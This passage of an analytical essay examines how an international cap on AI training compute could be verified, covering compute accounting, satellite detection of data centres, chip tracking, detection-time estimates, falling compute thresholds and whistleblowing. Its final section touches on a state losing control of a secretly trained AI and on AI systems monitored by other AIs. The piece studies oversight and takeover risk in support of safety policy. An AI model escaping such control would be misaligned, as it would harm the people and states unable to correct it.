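AI chips are dual-use, like the fermenters in a Soviet germ laboratory, but under a compute cap inspectors would mostly not have to judge what the chips were for. The comparison with germs works better for a trained model, which a developer can copy as a file, much as a scientist can regrow a culture from a tiny sample. Inspectors therefore need to find the training run before it ends.

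Iraq put its secret separation machines at Tuwaitha in buildings that inspectors had no reason to enter. An AI developer could similarly carry out a forbidden run at a declared data centre, alongside permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests "compute accounting" as a safeguard. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check whether the unexplained chip hours would be enough for a violation.

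At a typical speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of them, the remaining 7.2 million are enough for about a tenth of the run. But after ten months, the unexplained hours would add up to a complete run, so inspectors would have to keep a running total, as the IAEA does for missing nuclear material.

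A company that falsified its register would be acting like the Soviet whaling fleets. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing and publish how much of it goes into improving their models. They accept that the basic scheme could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That is far less than the third or so of its whale catch that the Soviet Union hid, but for a company with a million chips it amounts to 60,000 chips, enough to finish the forbidden run in 48 days.

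Whalers had to report fin whales they had not caught to explain the oil and meat on board. AI inspectors can also check records against physical evidence, for example by comparing a company's log with the power its data centre used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this method among others.

### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre must be to escape detection. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. They put the limit at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW of power demand, if the owner does not try to hide the site. Satellites can usually tell a data centre of that size from other buildings.

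Smaller sites are much harder to find, partly because there are so many candidates. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, so a search that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of them would produce 100 to 300 false alarms.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which software examined satellite pictures. The software recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they can combine pictures with informants and intercepted messages, but a government hiding a site would take precautions. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that such a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

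American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar without Soviet help. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their cooperation. But Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

### Tracking the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Iraq, by contrast, chose calutrons partly because it could obtain or build the main parts without attracting attention. Koopmanschap and Barten think no country can now build a secret factory for leading AI chips, and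 expect this to remain true for some years.

Chips sold before an agreement are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Inspectors faced a similar problem in 1992, when they had to check North Korea's first declaration of the plutonium it had produced before they arrived.

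*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. The project thinks the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario. If the other 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, a government would have about 300,000 of them. If these were as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. Even very good tracking might therefore fail to prevent one run at the cap, though it would limit how far a cheater could go beyond it.

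The project's estimate is also uncertain. A discussion under the project's follow-up post, *additional research for plan a*, quotes an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for the share of the world's AI computing that China could divert without giving the United States clear evidence. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

A developer also no longer has to put all its chips in one building. Rahman simulated training runs spread over many small sites and found that they could exceed the caps in current laws and proposals. The cost rises from under two million dollars for 10²⁴ operations to several billion for 10²⁶. Spreading out the work also wastes much of the computing, so that in the simulation a dispersed run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model no better than an ordinary run of about 2 × 10²⁵ would. Rahman extrapolates from smaller experiments,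 so the real losses could be larger or smaller. Rahman recommends countermeasures that include chip tracking, forensic accounting and a requirement to register groups of chips by their memory as well as their speed.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three come from equipment: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warn that states could probably get around the equipment until researchers have done much more work on it.

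Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them sooner. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of development. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend more on access and people than on monitoring devices, as the inspections in Iraq did in 1991.

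### How long a secret run would take

A secret project that used fewer chips would have to run for longer, which would give others more time to detect it. An H100 working at about 40 per cent of its maximum speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, 100,000 chips need about 29 days (2.5 million seconds) to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 chips need about 289 days.

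The larger site would draw roughly 100 MW and the smaller one 10 MW, but each would use about 69 gigawatt-hours over the whole run. A cheater with fewer chips would have a less conspicuous site, but the run would take ten times as long, giving others more time to notice it.

We assume that a new site takes 18 months to build and that others are equally likely to expose the project at any time. If the project lasts *T* years and the average detection lag is *D* years, the chance of finishing undetected is *e*^(−*T*/*D*). The table also shows the case where the chips are already installed.

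| Project | Total time | Average lag of 10 years | Average lag of 1 year | Average lag of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, new site | 19 months | 85% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 chips, new site | 27½ months | 80% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 chips, existing site | 29 days | 99% | 92% | 73% |
| 10,000 chips, existing site | 289 days | 92% | 45% | 4% |

If a cheater has to build a new site, others have many months to discover it. But a cheater with 100,000 chips already in place would probably finish a forbidden run before being caught, even if detection took only three months on average. Inspectors at existing data centres would therefore need to detect such a run within days or weeks.

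Detection must also leave time for a response. If rivals take a year on average to discover a project and another three months to stop it, the cheater's chance of success at a large new site rises from 21 to 26 per cent. A 29-day run at an existing site would finish before rivals could stop it, even if they discovered it immediately. The Krasnoyarsk radar left much more time for a response, because it was still unfinished years after the Americans found it.

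A secret AI project might be discovered more quickly or more slowly than the violations in the four historical cases. Iraq's enrichment programme stayed secret for about ten years while inspectors checked only declared material, and nobody was inspecting Soviet germ laboratories. A treaty with chip tracking and challenge inspections should therefore expose a large project sooner than those cases suggest.

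However, the earlier violations lasted long enough that others could be slow to notice the clues. American analysts took at least six months to recognise the signs of the Sverdlovsk emergency in their satellite pictures, far longer than the 29-day run. It is also unrealistic to assume that the chance of exposure is constant, because chip purchases and construction probably attract more attention than a month of computing.

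### How better algorithms weaken the cap

The calculation may be wrong to assume that a model worth worrying about needs at least 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A developer could therefore have obeyed the reference rule and still made some of the most capable models of 2026.

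IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and also warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

A lower cap covers more models but is harder to enforce. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 10,000 chips about 29 days or 1,000 chips about 289 days, so a cheater could use a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the computing needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in about two years. Governments would then have to either keep the old cap and allow increasingly capable models, or lower it and find much smaller sites.

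A count of the operations used to train an AI model may stop measuring how dangerous the model is, just as the IWC's blue whale unit failed to show the state of each whale species. The ABM Treaty's limits on radars had less of this problem, because a radar needs a large antenna to produce a narrow beam at a given wavelength. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for training an AI model, so the blue whale unit may be a better comparison.

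Compute caps would still have some use despite the disclosure. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's leading models. If that guess is right, a cap at or just below this level would still have stopped such a model in 2026, but a fixed cap would become less useful as algorithms improve.

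Governments could limit capability instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan sees value in the measure but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A capability limit also would not help inspectors find a secret model, because they could test only the models they knew about.

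Another option is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including some aimed at covert projects. But a researcher can develop an idea with much less equipment than a full training run needs. Such a rule would share some weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention, because small laboratories are hard to find and their work can have several purposes.

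### A larger prize and a faster payoff

Soviet whaling and the Krasnoyarsk radar brought little military advantage, and Iraq's enrichment plants were still years from supplying enough uranium for a bomb. A secret AI project might bring a larger gain more quickly if the model it produced could help design the next one.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes an extreme version of this concern. It considers a pause in which countries and companies accumulate chips while the agreement forbids certain software techniques. A defector that already had the chips could start using those techniques almost immediately. Forethought warns that one secret project might reach superintelligence "within a week" and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

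The AI Futures Project, by contrast, estimates that a government with only the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain such an advantage. The estimates are compatible because they concern different amounts of computing power. Both are forecasts about AI that nobody has built, so the figures deserve less confidence than the reasoning behind them. If Forethought is right, an agreement that lets chip stocks grow freely gives less warning than one that also limits them. The ABM Treaty limited large radars for the same purpose, to give more warning.

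A government with many declared chips might not need to hide for long, because it could expel the inspectors and race openly. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post defending the scenario's proposals, describes the breakdown of an agreement as a bigger risk than a covert project. The two risks are connected, because a country can prepare in secret and then leave openly, as North Korea did with the NPT.

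Faster development also lets a cheater get further before it is detected. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* described an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a cheater worked at double the previous speed and went undetected for six months, it would make as much progress as used to take a year.

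### How many people would know

The Soviet biological programme gave most of its staff a cover story. A secret AI project could be much smaller, but the engineers running a large training job could hardly avoid knowing how many chips they were using.

Suppose 500 people know about a violation, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is 39 per cent. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to one in 10,000, the combined chance falls to about 5 per cent. Having many insiders therefore makes exposure much less likely in a country where people are afraid to talk than in one where they are not.

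Baker and colleagues likewise say the value of whistleblower programmes is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Rewards and safe ways to leave the country could help. Vladimir Pasechnik told British officials about Biopreparat only after he reached the West.

Some proposals also include monitoring where leading AI researchers work, since it might be a sign of a secret project if a well-known scientist suddenly stopped publishing or changed jobs. These methods may become less useful as AI takes over more of the research. McCandlish expects AI to do a growing share of the work on algorithms, which could allow a future secret project to employ fewer people.

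### The danger to the cheater

A state that secretly trains a powerful AI may lose control of it. This gives the state a reason to comply that does not depend on inspectors or foreign penalties. In the earlier inequality, cheating paid when (1 − *p*)*G* was greater than *pL*. Let *r* be the chance that the cheater loses control of the finished AI, and *H* the harm it would then suffer. Cheating now pays when

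(1 − *p*)[(1 − *r*)*G* − *rH*] > *pL*.

Suppose the gain *G* is 100, the penalty *L* is 20, the harm *H* is 500, and rivals have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project in time. With no danger of losing control, the two sides of the inequality are 50 and 10, so the state cheats. At a 10 per cent danger they are 20 and 10, and it still cheats. At 20 per cent the left side falls to −10, and the state complies. Even if no country is willing to impose a penalty, any danger above about 17 per cent is enough to deter the state. This partly answers Iklé's objection, because the state can be deterred without anyone making sacrifices to punish it.

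Secrecy could also make the project more dangerous. *Introducing Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes keeping AI systems in secure data centres where AI from other companies and countries monitors them, while people and test systems search for weaknesses. A covert project could not invite foreign reviewers, and its managers would rush to finish before anyone discovered it. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, because they are so uncertain about aligning it with human aims.

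But this danger deters only leaders who believe in it. In the same example, leaders who think the danger is 5 per cent will cheat even if the true figure is 30 per cent. Managers who want money for the project have reason to give them the lower figure, just as the people who ran the Soviet violations had their own budgets and production targets to protect.

Distrust can weaken the deterrent further. A state might be certain that its rival will finish a secret project unless it finishes first. With a 20 per cent risk of losing control, and setting aside foreign penalties, winning the race has an expected value of −20 for the state. If it stays out, it faces the same 20 per cent chance of a harm of 500, plus an 80 per cent chance of domination by a successful rival. If domination is a harm of 100, staying out has an expected value of −180, so the state will race even though it expects a net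 loss. Credible inspections matter even to a frightened government, because they can show it that the rival has stopped.

Soviet history gives some reason to doubt that fear of an accident would stop a secret project. After the deaths in Sverdlovsk, the military moved its anthrax production to another plant instead of ending it. But the harm was local, and Soviet leaders could expect to survive another accident. A government that believed an uncontrolled AI could remove it from power would have a stronger reason to stop, but no earlier treaty violation shows how leaders behave when they face that risk.
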